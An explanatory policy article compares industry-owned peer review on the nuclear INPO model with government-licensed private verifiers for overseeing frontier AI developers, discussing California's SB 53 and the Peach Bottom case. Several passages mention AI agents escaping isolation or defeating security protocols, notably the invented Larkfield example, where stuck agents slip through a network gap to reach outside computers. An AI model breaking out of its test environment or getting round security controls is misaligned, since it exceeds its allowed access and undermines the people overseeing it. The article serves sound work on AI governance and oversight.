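# Industry-owned peer review and government-licensed private verifiers for frontier AI

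## The two designs in outline

Industry-owned peer review and government-licensed private verification are two ways of checking whether the companies that build the most capable AI systems manage the dangers well. In industry-owned peer review, the companies jointly own and fund an association whose experts inspect each member. US nuclear operators have worked this way since 1979, through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). In government-licensed private verification, a government sets a level of safety and licenses private bodies to judge whether companies reach it. Each company pays one of these bodies to assess it. Proponents call this design a regulatory market.

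Both designs assign inspection to private organizations. One common reason is doubt that governments can do it alone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends private auditors partly so that safety does not depend entirely on governments having the necessary expertise, capacity and agility.

### Frontier developers and their frameworks

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The exact threshold varies by definition. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets it by computing power. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties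 fall on "large" frontier developers, which also, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Brundage and colleagues instead include any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, because they think capability bears more directly on risk than computing power does. A company that found a way to train a very strong model with little computing power would fall below California's threshold but still meet theirs.

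A large frontier developer in California must write, publish, implement and comply with a *frontier AI framework*, a document describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft with no meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

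The framework describes the company's approach to ten matters. At its centre are the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that the company then applies, and the review of both before it releases the model or uses it extensively in-house. The rest is more administrative:

- national and international standards, and how the company takes them up
- the use of outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
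- rules for updating the framework
- security of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft or tampering
- response to safety incidents
- internal governance
- risks from the company's own use of its models, including a model that gets round oversight.

### What SB 53 leaves open

A published framework raises two further questions: whether it is good enough, and whether the company follows it.

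The statute offers very little on the first point. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final bill, notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a big company could in effect write that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks them unimportant. That is an extreme case, and customers and the press would presumably object. But SB 53 holds each developer to its own promises, so a vague promise is safer than a precise one. A developer that regrets a promise can also rewrite its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

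On the second question, the law sets penalties but doesn't provide for an inspector. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's Attorney General can sue to collect. The developer may not make materially false statements about its compliance, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, the developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Nearly all of this information comes from inside the company. ARI expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions.

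A developer also does not have to hire outside evaluators. Its framework must describe how it uses third parties, and the report it publishes with each new model must state how much outside evaluators were involved. It would seem lawful to report that none were involved.

Legislators had considered a stronger version of the bill, which would have required every large developer to retain an independent auditor each year from 2030, according to CalMatters' bill tracker, *SB 53* (2025). The auditor would have reported on whether the company had substantially complied with its own safety protocol and sent a summary to the Attorney General. An earlier analysis by the same Assembly committee explains that the requirement was set to start late to give the nascent AI auditing industry time to grow. Legislators then removed the requirement in amendments meant to address opponents' concerns, and the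 maximum penalty was reduced from $10 million to $1 million. The audit would have addressed only half the problem, because it would have measured the company against its own protocol, however weak that protocol was.

The law's defenders see it as a beginning. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a division of labour in which companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. The title phrase comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned. Tino Cuéllar contributed to both, so the paper is not an independent assessment of the report. John Bailey, in *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), also supports beginning with compulsory disclosure, because AI moves too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.

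That is a reasonable case for passing SB 53 first, but verification still has to be arranged, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. New York and Illinois now have the same gap, because they have since enacted frontier AI laws built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In November 2026 Newsom's administration recommended mandatory safety standards and licensed private verifiers to test against them. Those recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*.

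### Evaluation, audit, certification, licence

People use several terms for outside checking, often loosely. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US advocacy organization, groups them under "third-party assessment" in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). Four of these terms need to be distinguished.

An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluators might check whether it can plan the synthesis of a toxin, or whether it misleads its operators when a task goes badly. Brundage and colleagues also use the word for measurements of a whole organisation, but the narrower sense is more useful. Evaluations are less reliable than their scores make them seem. CDT warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend.

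In an *audit*, an auditor compares a company's practices, controls, records and public claims with a stated standard. Brundage and colleagues argue that a serious audit of a frontier developer needs deep and secure access to non-public information, which may include the model's internals, governance records and interviews with staff. A company could run excellent evaluations and still fail an audit if the auditor found that managers never read the results.

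*Certification* is a formal statement that a company or product meets a standard. It gives customers, insurers and courts a short answer they can use, but adds no evidence to the audit or evaluation behind it. Its value depends on who issues it and what a company loses without it.

A *licence* is a government's revocable permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. In a regulatory market, the government licenses the verifier, and the verifier assesses the developer. California's forms of state approval are weaker. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, anyone who sells certain AI compliance audits in the state will have to register from 2029, while a higher state credential, "independent verification organization", is voluntary. California does not require developers to buy an audit from either kind of body.

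### Five questions that sort the designs

The same audit can be very useful or almost worthless, depending on the position of the people who carry it out. Five questions help clarify that position.

1. **Who owns the reviewer?** Owners appoint the management and set the budget.
2. **Who selects and pays it?** A reviewer that lives on one client's fees has a reason to keep the client content, whoever the owners are.
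3. **Who writes the standard?** A strict check against a weak standard will find little.
4. **Who sees the findings?** Staff may speak more frankly when the report stays private, but then the public has to take the result on trust.
5. **Who can impose a consequence?** If nobody can, the company is free to file the report and carry on.

The table gives the answers for four arrangements, each in its plainest form.

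| | Self-assessment | Industry-owned peer review | Licensed verifiers | Government inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who owns the reviewer?** | The developer | The developers jointly, through their association | Private owners, under a government licence | The state |
| **Who selects and pays it?** | The developer | The association picks the team; members' dues pay for it | The developer picks a licensed verifier and pays its fee | The state picks the inspectors; taxes or industry fees pay for them |
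| **Who writes the standard?** | The developer | The association | The government sets the outcome; verifiers work out the detailed requirements and tests | The legislature and the agency |
| **Who sees the findings?** | The developer, and the public as far as the developer publishes or the law demands | The inspected member and the association; others only by agreement or law | The developer and the verifier; the government and the public as far as the law provides | The agency, and the public subject to secrecy rules |
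| **Who can impose a consequence?** | The developer's own management | The association, through peer pressure and the terms of membership | The verifier, by refusing certification; the government, by acting against the developer or the verifier's licence | The agency, through orders and penalties, or a court at its request |

Under self-assessment, the developer holds almost every position. Under peer review, a single industry association sends its own team, so the individual company no longer chooses its reviewer, but developers as a group still own the association and set the standard. Licensed verifiers have owners outside the industry, and the government has the final say on the outcome, but the developer still chooses its verifier and may pick a lenient one. Each design therefore fixes a problem that the other leaves in place, and much of the debate between them is about which of these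 positions matters most.

A government inspectorate would remove the developer from every row of the table, provided that the state can recruit people able to do the work. California's legislature went partway in that direction in 2024 when it passed SB 1047, which would have created a state Board of Frontier Models to issue guidance and set auditing standards, but Governor Newsom vetoed the bill.

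An actual scheme need not adopt every feature in a column of the table. The experts behind California's November 2026 recommendations want licensed private verifiers, but they also suggest that the state consider having its officials assign evaluations to the verifiers, so that developers no longer hire their own, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. That would change one cell of the table, arguably the most important in its column.

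### An invented example: Larkfield

Larkfield and every detail about it are invented, but its fault is plausible. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), California Governor Newsom pointed to AI agents that had worked, sometimes independently and sometimes collectively, to defeat AI companies' security protocols.

Larkfield is a large frontier developer under SB 53. It builds agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by operating software on their own, and tests them in an environment that is supposed to have no route to the open internet. The agents may fetch software packages from an internal copy of a public library, but a badly written network rule lets some of those requests through to outside servers. Occasionally, an agent that is stuck on a task finds this gap and reaches someone else's computer.

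No one has been harmed so far. Two network engineers know about the fault and have asked for three weeks to rebuild the environment. The next model is due out in two weeks, and their manager has postponed the repair until after the release. Larkfield promises in its published framework that it tests agents "in appropriately isolated environments".

Under SB 53 alone, the fault could easily go unfixed. Larkfield must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but this is probably not one. The legal definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The periodic summary on internal use might mention the gap, but Larkfield would decide how to describe it. Whether the company has broken its framework depends on the meaning of "appropriately",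 a word the company itself chose.

One of the engineers could go to the Attorney General. SB 53's protection against retaliation covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may not include a network engineer. If it doesn't, the engineer would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

An outside reviewer would first have to find the gap, even though the environment behaves properly on most days. The reviewer would then have to decide how much isolation is enough, which the framework does not specify, and persuade or force Larkfield to fix the gap before the release in two weeks.

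## How an industry-owned peer review body works

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has sent reviewers into US nuclear plants for more than four decades without any legal power to punish what they find. The utilities founded it in 1979, after part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential inquiry into the accident, the Kemeny Commission, helped persuade them that they had to police themselves. INPO describes its structure and methods in a chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026 by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors. The chapter is a good source on INPO's procedures, but a less neutral one on its success because INPO wrote it.

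### Owners, money and staff

INPO is a not-for-profit corporation. Its board consists of its own chief executive, whom the board elects, and chief executives of the member companies. Every company with a licence to operate or build a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged continuously, and there are now 22 members. Their dues supply most of INPO's budget of about $110 million. The board approves the dues each year, and each member pays according to how many plant sites and reactors it has. A single utility therefore can't switch to a more lenient reviewer, but the utilities acting together could withhold most of INPO's funding.

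An advisory council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry reviews INPO's work, but it can only advise. INPO also does not lobby for nuclear power. That separation is important, and the offshore drilling industry lacked it. The American Petroleum Institute both wrote safety standards for drilling and lobbied for the drillers. An industry representative told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, which President Obama appointed in 2010, that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost any operator could reach.

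INPO has about 305 permanent employees. Utilities lend it more, usually for 18 to 24 months, which brings the total to roughly 375. It also expected to borrow about 650 people for short assignments in 2025. Borrowing staff gives INPO reviewers who know what a well-run control room looks like today. These reviewers take what they've seen back to their own plants, but they also return to careers in the industry they have been judging.

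### How INPO reviews a plant

INPO measures a plant against its *performance objectives and criteria*, a common standard covering 15 areas of the plant's work. Reviewers look at maintenance, chemistry and fire protection, as well as how well managers lead and whether staff put safety first. INPO writes the standard with its members and often sets it above the legal minimum. Its reviewers judge how far a plant falls short of excellent practice, whereas NRC inspectors check compliance with federal rules.

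INPO reviews each plant about every two years, alternating between full peer reviews and smaller site visits. Full reviews follow the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, INPO's international counterpart, and have typically involved 18 to 25 specialists. The smaller visits start with a core team of four, and INPO adds others if the plant has been struggling. INPO also runs narrower technical reviews, on generator failures for example, which typically take a week of preparation and a week at the plant.

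Before the team arrives, INPO staff review the plant's operating data and observe the plant at busy times, such as refuelling shutdowns. On site, the team observes people at work and tests operating crews on a simulator under abnormal and emergency conditions. It writes up each serious gap, with its causes, and gives the plant an overall grade from 1 to 5, where 5 is the worst. The team presents its results to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting. It often adds impressions that it can't yet prove, so that the company can act on a problem before it appears in the data.

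Other utilities' chief executives also learn the result. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the chief executives the latest grades of every utility, by name.

INPO then checks that the plant has corrected what the team found. Between visits, a monitoring leader tracks about six stations using the data they submit and reports to each station's managers twice a quarter. The weakest plants need a recovery plan and get help from INPO and other utilities. In *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026), Place, an INPO executive vice president, said that just under 70 percent of stations were in the category that needs the least attention.

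Plants must also report their mishaps. A plant has six business days after discovery to send INPO a first record of the most urgent kind, and 30 or 90 days for others. INPO looks for patterns and circulates reports on what it learns. Members must act on the recommendations in the two most serious classes of these reports, and reviewers check on the next visit that they have. So a fault at one plant can lead to repairs at dozens of others before the next scheduled inspection.

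### Why utilities comply

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees explains why utilities accepted peer inspection. After Three Mile Island, they understood that a bad accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Each company's future depended on the least careful operator in the country, which it did not control. A utility that might otherwise have resented inspectors therefore had a reason to want them, especially at other companies' plants, and it could hardly demand those inspections while refusing its own.

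INPO can escalate when a common interest isn't enough to make a stubborn member change. Its chief executive can go to the member's chief executive and then to the member's board of directors. The utility may have to appear before INPO's board, where it faces the heads of other utilities. As a last step, INPO can suspend the utility's membership.

Many INPO members also have a financial reason to do well in its evaluations. They buy cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a collective insurer, and have authorised INPO to give it their evaluation reports. The insurer looks for problems that could affect whether it can insure a plant. INPO's results also influence members' premiums, so a poor grade can cost a member money even if nobody outside the industry sees it.

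The NRC backs up this system with its power to fine a utility or close its plant, and a company that defies its peers knows that the agency may step in. INPO tries not to act as the NRC's informant. When its staff find something the law requires a utility to report, they tell the utility first, so that it can report the matter itself. But if the utility breaks federal rules and fails to report it, INPO has committed to making sure that the NRC finds out.

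### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, shows how much of INPO's influence came from each of these sources. Zack Pate, then INPO's president, set out the history in a letter to a committee of the board of Philadelphia Electric, the plant's owner. Austin (1988) forwarded it to the NRC on the company's behalf, with a covering letter that accepted responsibility. The chronology is INPO's own, written with hindsight, but the company didn't dispute its outline.

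INPO's reviewers found clear signs of decline in December 1984 and told the company's chief executive and chief operating officer. They came back early, in December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. They listed 431 shortfalls, 141 of them involving staff performance, according to *Incident Chronology at Peach Bottom Atomic Power Plant*, a record by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards at the station were "unacceptably low". Managers were defensive at the exit meeting, so INPO sent a further letter. In April 1986 Pate travelled to Philadelphia to see the two top executives privately about a recent error in moving the control rods, which regulate the reactor's power.

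The government was also applying pressure. In June 1986 the NRC imposed a $200,000 penalty for a series of mistakes by licensed operators. INPO's team returned in October, found some improvement and raised the grade to 4. In November the NRC's chairman met the chief executive privately.

On 31 March 1987, less than five months after the exit meeting for that review, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Operators had been sleeping on shift, and the NRC chairman later said the order was based on both their behaviour and management's failure to correct it. After an internal investigation, the company told INPO that essentially all of the control room operators were alleged to have been asleep or inattentive at some point in the preceding months.

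INPO had identified the decline 27 months before the shutdown and repeatedly raised it with the company's top executives. They responded with an improvement programme that didn't change how the control room was run. INPO's reviewers also don't seem to have caught the worst of the problem. Either they missed how bad the crews already were in October 1986, or the crews became much worse soon after the review.

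INPO had more influence after the shutdown. At the chief executive's request, it formed a panel of five people from the industry to advise on recovery. In August 1987 Pate told the board's committee that the company's plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that any improvement was unlikely to last because head office had not changed. In September the executives still told the NRC's commissioners that the trouble was mainly at the plant. The commissioners rejected that view, and an NRC spokesman called the chairman's rebuke the "strongest tongue-lashing" he had heard from him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987). INPO's reviewers put the plant back in the lowest grade the same month.

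Even then, the company refused in early December to let INPO see the records of the internal investigation, and gave way only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had an inherent right to the facts. The investigation's interviews included a report that everybody in the control room had been asleep at the same time, and others that operators had played video games and had rubber-band fights.

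INPO raised supervision and "culture" with Philadelphia Electric Company's chief executive in 1984. The company's *Plan for Restart of Peach Bottom Atomic Power Station* put plant leadership and station culture first. By the end of January 1988 the company had hired 29 people from outside for its nuclear organisation and was searching for an outsider to lead it.

INPO was better at explaining the problem than at making the company deal with it. Its years of private warnings led to programmes and reorganisations, whereas the shutdown order stopped the plant and gave the government control over its restart. INPO then helped to keep attention on head office, though NRC officials' own doubts about the recovery plan also contributed. The case suggests that peer review works best alongside a regulator that can act on the same facts, and gives much less reason to think that peer review could replace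 one.

### The case for an AI version

David Victor, a professor of innovation and public policy at UC San Diego, proposed an AI equivalent of INPO in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026. He sits on INPO's independent advisory board, so he knows the institute well but isn't impartial about it.

Victor separates two jobs that people tend to group together as regulation. One is learning about new risks and showing companies, policymakers and the public how to avoid the worst of them. The other is imposing binding rules, with penalties for companies that break them. He says INPO does the first job, and thinks the AI executives now calling for regulation mostly mean that job too. He worries that some firms, and apparently the Trump administration, fear the second so much that they will reject both.

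It is useful to distinguish sharing lessons from imposing rules, because companies could begin learning from one another's failures long before any legislature agreed on rules. INPO does both. It grades its members, and its most serious reports contain instructions they have to follow, though it lacks the means to enforce them against a member determined to resist. An AI association that only collected lessons would be much weaker than INPO.

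Victor would start the association with a few big developers working in the United States and then expand it. He wants it to hire its own well-paid engineers, because he doubts that developers will lend their best people or risk their trade secrets. He also wants it to be independent of the companies it inspects. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, had just called for "embedded evaluators" inside AI companies, which Victor thinks would serve a similar function but lack the necessary independence.

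Akhil Bhardwaj made a related case in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, published in Live Science in October 2026. He writes that the largest AI firms increasingly understand that they are hostages of one another. He considers government regulation essential, but he is more immediately concerned with whether companies can act on their own before they lose credibility and face legal consequences. He points to an AI system that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia, and fears that a later incident could shut down an electricity grid or a municipal water supply.

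AI firms are in a different position from the utilities Rees described, though. When one utility was careless, the others had reason to restrain it, because its accident would hurt them. Bhardwaj adds that when one AI firm pushes ahead recklessly, its rivals may feel compelled to follow. AI firms can face both pressures at once. Fear of a shared scandal gives them a reason to support an association with strict reviewers, but fear of falling behind gives each member a reason to want strict review only for its rivals.

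The strength of the first fear is uncertain. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argued that a single large AI disaster could undermine public trust and stall innovation, much as nuclear accidents had done. That is plausible, but it is a forecast, whereas the utilities joined INPO after a reactor core had melted. Victor himself doubts that any AI incident so far is serious enough to push the companies to do the same.

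INPO's separate contribution to the industry's performance is also hard to measure, because nobody can observe the same reactors over four decades without it. Victor credits the institute with making the industry both safer and more profitable. American plants now run very reliably. INPO puts their median capability factor, roughly the share of its potential output that a plant can deliver, above 93 percent. But the NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout, and Place gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit and mentions several other industry bodies alongside INPO.

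### Where the nuclear comparison weakens

By the time of the Deepwater Horizon commission's report, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. Because nuclear plants are similar, a reviewer who has spent years at one can recognise a badly kept pump or a slack control room at another. All the stations that INPO follows now submit the same data, which Place considers very important for comparing them. AI developers have no common set of measurements like this. They keep many details of their models secret, and the next model may behave in ways that the last one did not.

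In an interview for KPBS's *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, Victor conceded part of this. He distinguished the risk of operating a technology from the risk of inventing it, as when a laboratory creates a dangerous organism that then escapes. Nuclear power mostly offers lessons about operation. He would look to other industries, such as genetic engineering, for lessons about invention.

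Still, much of what goes wrong at an AI company is operational. Reviewers could compare how developers isolate their test environments, who can copy a model's weights, and what managers do when an engineer raises an alarm, even if the models differ. INPO is now making the same assumption about new reactor designs. Place expects most of its lessons about people and routine equipment to carry over. INPO is also negotiating nondisclosure agreements with developers who want to protect their designs. Some newcomers see INPO as red tape, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*.

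When INPO began, an electric utility typically served its own territory and lost little by showing a distant utility how it trained its operators. Frontier developers sell to the same customers and compete for the same engineers. Competitors can still share safety information, as some US utilities that now compete with each other do through INPO. But a utility reveals very little about the electricity it sells by explaining how it repaired a valve, while a reviewer on loan from a rival AI developer could learn when the company's next model is due and how the company trained it.

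Antitrust law and confidentiality are further obstacles. When the Deepwater Horizon commission suggested an INPO for oil, the Oil & Gas Journal editorial *The spill report* pointed out that collective action by oil executives raises antitrust concerns that are less of a problem for regulated utilities. It added that companies would have reason to worry about exposing proprietary information. Both objections apply at least as well to AI developers, particularly if their association discussed when members should release models. Using permanent staff, as Victor prefers, would reduce leaks of secrets, but the association would lose the steady supply of current practitioners who keep INPO's reviews up to date.

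Frontier AI developers can operate without the government's permission, which seems the most serious difference between them and nuclear operators. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* recounts the Deepwater Horizon commission's three reasons to think that the nuclear industry's peer review model could suit oil: companies in each industry share a reputation, they know more than any government body could, and they cannot operate without the government's permission. The first two plausibly apply to frontier developers too. The commission also intended peer review to work alongside a regulator. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, told reporters that a new oil industry body would come in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

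Victor agrees. He told KPBS that almost all successful self-regulation has happened with a government ready to step in, and he sees too little threat of that from Washington. He hopes that fear of lawsuits, and of what a later government might do, will partly make up for it. Lawsuits are a weaker backstop than the NRC was at Peach Bottom, because they generally come after the damage and can take years. The NRC may be weakening too. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) reported that the agency faced cuts in funding and staff.

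### Larkfield as a member

Suppose that Larkfield, the invented developer from the previous section, belongs to an association that works like INPO. Larkfield's isolation fault occasionally lets agents reach outside computers. The repair takes three weeks, but the next model is due out in two.

A scheduled review would probably come at the wrong time, since the association visits only about every two years. Reporting between visits is more likely to help. If Larkfield treated the fault as urgent, it would have six business days to tell the association, which leaves a little time before the release. If it chose a slower category, the model would be released first. If another member had reported a similar fault months earlier, the association could already have instructed every developer to check its network rules, and Larkfield's engineers would have had a much stronger argument for the repair.

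If reviewers did see the fault, they would have some advantages. People who have built such environments would know where to look. The two engineers might speak more freely to a team that keeps its reports private. The association would also have its own standard for isolation, so Larkfield could no longer rely on its own reading of "appropriately". Most usefully, the team would take the matter straight to the chief executive, who may not know that a manager postponed the repair. A reasonable chief executive might well delay the release then, and no one would need legal power to make that happen.

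A chief executive who thought a competitor was about to launch might decide otherwise. The association could then go to Larkfield's board, call the company before the heads of its rivals and threaten to suspend it. Each step takes time, and Larkfield has two weeks. Its rivals would also gain from a delay, so Larkfield could dismiss even honest criticism as an attempt to slow it down. A bad grade would not raise Larkfield's premiums unless the developers had also copied the insurance arrangement.

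People resisting INPO at a nuclear plant would also have had to consider the NRC. Larkfield has no equivalent concern, because the Attorney General would first have to learn of the fault and then prove that it broke the company's framework. The association could not stop the release, and it might not be able to inspect the repair until long after the model was in use.

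## How a market of licensed private verifiers works

In a regulatory market, a government licenses private companies to oversee AI developers. Unlike an industry association, these companies can stop a developer that ignores them. Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have worked on the idea since 2019. They set out the current version in *Regulatory Markets* (2026), an article in the journal Jurimetrics. Both have had ties to the industry. Anthropic would have to buy the oversight the article proposes, and Hadfield was advising OpenAI when an earlier version came out in 2023.

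The proposal has changed considerably. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020), first released in December 2019, applied it to commercial drones, because an attacker could fool a drone's vision software with tiny changes to an image. Clark and Hadfield thought an industry consortium might run the market at first and later hand it to a public agency. A draft of *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) left out the drone plan and based the case on one failing in government and one in industry. The 2026 article adds an example about frontier models, in which a government starts the market itself. It is also more open about officials needing technical expertise of their own.

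### The two deficits

Hadfield and Clark start from what they call a *technical deficit*. Western governments tell developers to make AI fair, robust or safe, but don't specify what a system has to do to qualify. Regulators of ordinary products can be much more exact. In Canada, for example, a soft toy fails if its outer fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within a second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less.

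Private standards bodies have so far mostly supplied procedures for AI, though governments hope they will supply this sort of detail. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, a company must set objectives of its own choosing, assess its impacts and keep records. California's SB 53 leaves a similar choice to developers when they write their frameworks.

Hadfield and Clark don't want standards bodies to go much further, because of a *democratic deficit*, meaning that private organisations would make political choices without answering to the public. Most of the experts on ISO's committees work for companies that will adopt the standards, and outsiders have to pay to read them. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards and had to agree not to share them.

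Private engineers have written good safety standards before. The Franklin Institute did so for steam boilers in 1836, and Hadfield and Clark see no need for democratic oversight there, because everyone agreed that boilers on riverboats should not explode. They contrast this with discrimination, where people disagree about what is fair. By the same reasoning, the democratic deficit looks smaller for catastrophic risk, since almost everyone agrees that a chatbot should not help someone make a biological weapon. The remaining political questions are how much risk to accept and how much useful biology a model should refuse to discuss in order to reduce it.

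Hadfield and Clark propose that governments choose the goals while private companies compete to find the methods. The competition is meant mainly to attract investment. They cite an estimate that only 2 percent of AI research concerns safety, and they want engineers who build safety tools inside AI companies to be able to leave and sell those tools. Such tools might include models trained to attack other models, or software that continuously monitors a developer's systems.

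They also argue that governments are bad at developing such technology, but this is the least well supported part of the case. The UK created an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to develop tests. China's standards body already requires a generative model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. A dangerous model could still pass, and Hadfield and Clark note that nobody yet knows how the rules will affect quality and cost. Still, China's example shows that a state can write technical requirements quickly.

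### From an outcome to a licence

The market has four steps.

1. The government sets an outcome. This can be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety.
2. A private body applies for a licence and has to show that its methods achieve the outcome.
3. The law requires each developer to sign a contract with a licensed body. The contract, together with authority from the government, lets that body impose requirements and collect fines.
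4. The government checks the results. It can suspend a licence, attach conditions to it or revoke it.

Hadfield and Clark call the licensed bodies private regulators. That name fits their design better than "verifiers" because these bodies would write the detailed rules as well as check compliance with them.

A developer can switch to another verifier for a better offer. In theory, verifiers compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because the licence sets a minimum safety standard that all of them must meet. A verifier could gain clients by finding a cheaper way to run the same test, but would lose its licence if it tested less. This works only if the government can tell whether a verifier has become more efficient or is testing less.

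Licensing verifiers could make oversight easier by giving the government fewer organisations to supervise. Hadfield and Clark imagine an agency supervising five or ten verifiers instead of 1,000 AI companies, but there are far fewer frontier developers than that. They also warn that a market with only two or three developers would struggle, because each verifier needs several clients and has to be at risk of losing them. A government might end up supervising about as many verifiers as developers. It would also hesitate to revoke a verifier's licence if the other verifiers couldn't take on its clients.

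The government therefore has to maintain the market as well as oversee the outcome. It could cap each verifier's market share. In 2020, Clark and Hadfield suggested requiring verifiers to hand over a client's test results when the client leaves, to make switching easier. The government must also resist taking over after a well-publicised accident, because investors have less reason to fund new methods if they expect legislators to start dictating them.

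### What the precedents support

Clark and Hadfield examined four existing schemes in 2020, two of them as warnings. One warning was the US credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay. From the 1970s, companies issuing bonds paid for their own ratings, while regulators wrote those ratings into the rules for banks, insurers and pension funds. The Securities and Exchange Commission approved the agencies but did not supervise them, and it shielded them from lawsuits over the accuracy of their ratings. Many of their top ratings proved worthless in the 2008 financial crisis. By then so many rules relied on their ratings that nobody could credibly threaten to withdraw the agencies' approval.

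The other warning is the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing select and manage the staff who certified its aircraft on the agency's behalf. Government investigators had reported for years that the FAA did too little checking. They found one FAA inspector responsible for nearly 400 such staff at manufacturers who had reviewed the work of only nine in a year. An independent verifier would have removed the conflict of interest inside Boeing, but someone would still have had to supervise the verifier. In a regulatory market, developers' fees cover part of the cost of oversight, and taxpayers or some other source must cover the rest.

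Clark and Hadfield were more hopeful about medical devices. The Medical Device Single Audit Program lets a manufacturer satisfy regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States with a single private audit. Officials observe some of the audits to check the auditors' work. Participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. But the regulators still write the standards, which can prescribe in detail what a manufacturer must do.

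The scheme closest to the full design regulates lawyers in England and Wales. A 2007 law sets objectives that guide a public board when it approves lawyers' regulators. Nine regulators had approval when Clark and Hadfield wrote, but they had introduced few new methods. They competed very little because each mostly regulated one profession, so a solicitor who wanted a different regulator might have had to qualify as something else.

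A licence for frontier AI would have to combine broad outcomes set by government with real competition among verifiers, and neither the medical programme nor legal regulation shows the two working together. The medical programme shows that governments can supervise private auditors, but not that governments can let the auditors choose their own methods. Legal regulation had the right structure but hardly any market.

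### Using one licence in several countries

Most AI companies sell abroad, and Hadfield and Clark want to spare them a separate inspection in every country. A verifier could hold licences from several governments, and each government would set the outcome it requires and judge the verifier's methods for itself.

In one hypothetical example, seven verifiers assess facial recognition software. Three inspect the data used to train it, three run statistical tests on its results, and one asks jury-like panels of people to judge whether it treats groups fairly. Canada licenses all seven. Japan doesn't trust the panels, and the United Arab Emirates doesn't trust checks on training data alone. A company that chooses one of the statistical verifiers can therefore sell in all three countries. Governments could also agree to recognise one another's licences, as Clark and Hadfield had suggested for drones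 in Los Angeles and San Francisco.

This would let the United States and China use the same market without agreeing on a technical standard. But it suits facial recognition better than catastrophic risk. If Japan licenses a bad verifier of facial recognition, most of the harm stays in Japan, whereas a bad verifier of biological risk could lead to deaths anywhere. Poorer countries could save money by relying on richer countries' existing checks, but in 2020 Clark and Hadfield warned that governments as a whole might then spend too little on checking.

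### Measuring a disaster that hasn't happened

The design depends most on a government being able to tell whether a verifier achieves the outcome, even when officials don't know how to achieve it themselves. That is plausible for self-driving cars, because an agency can count the crashes among each verifier's clients and compare the rates.

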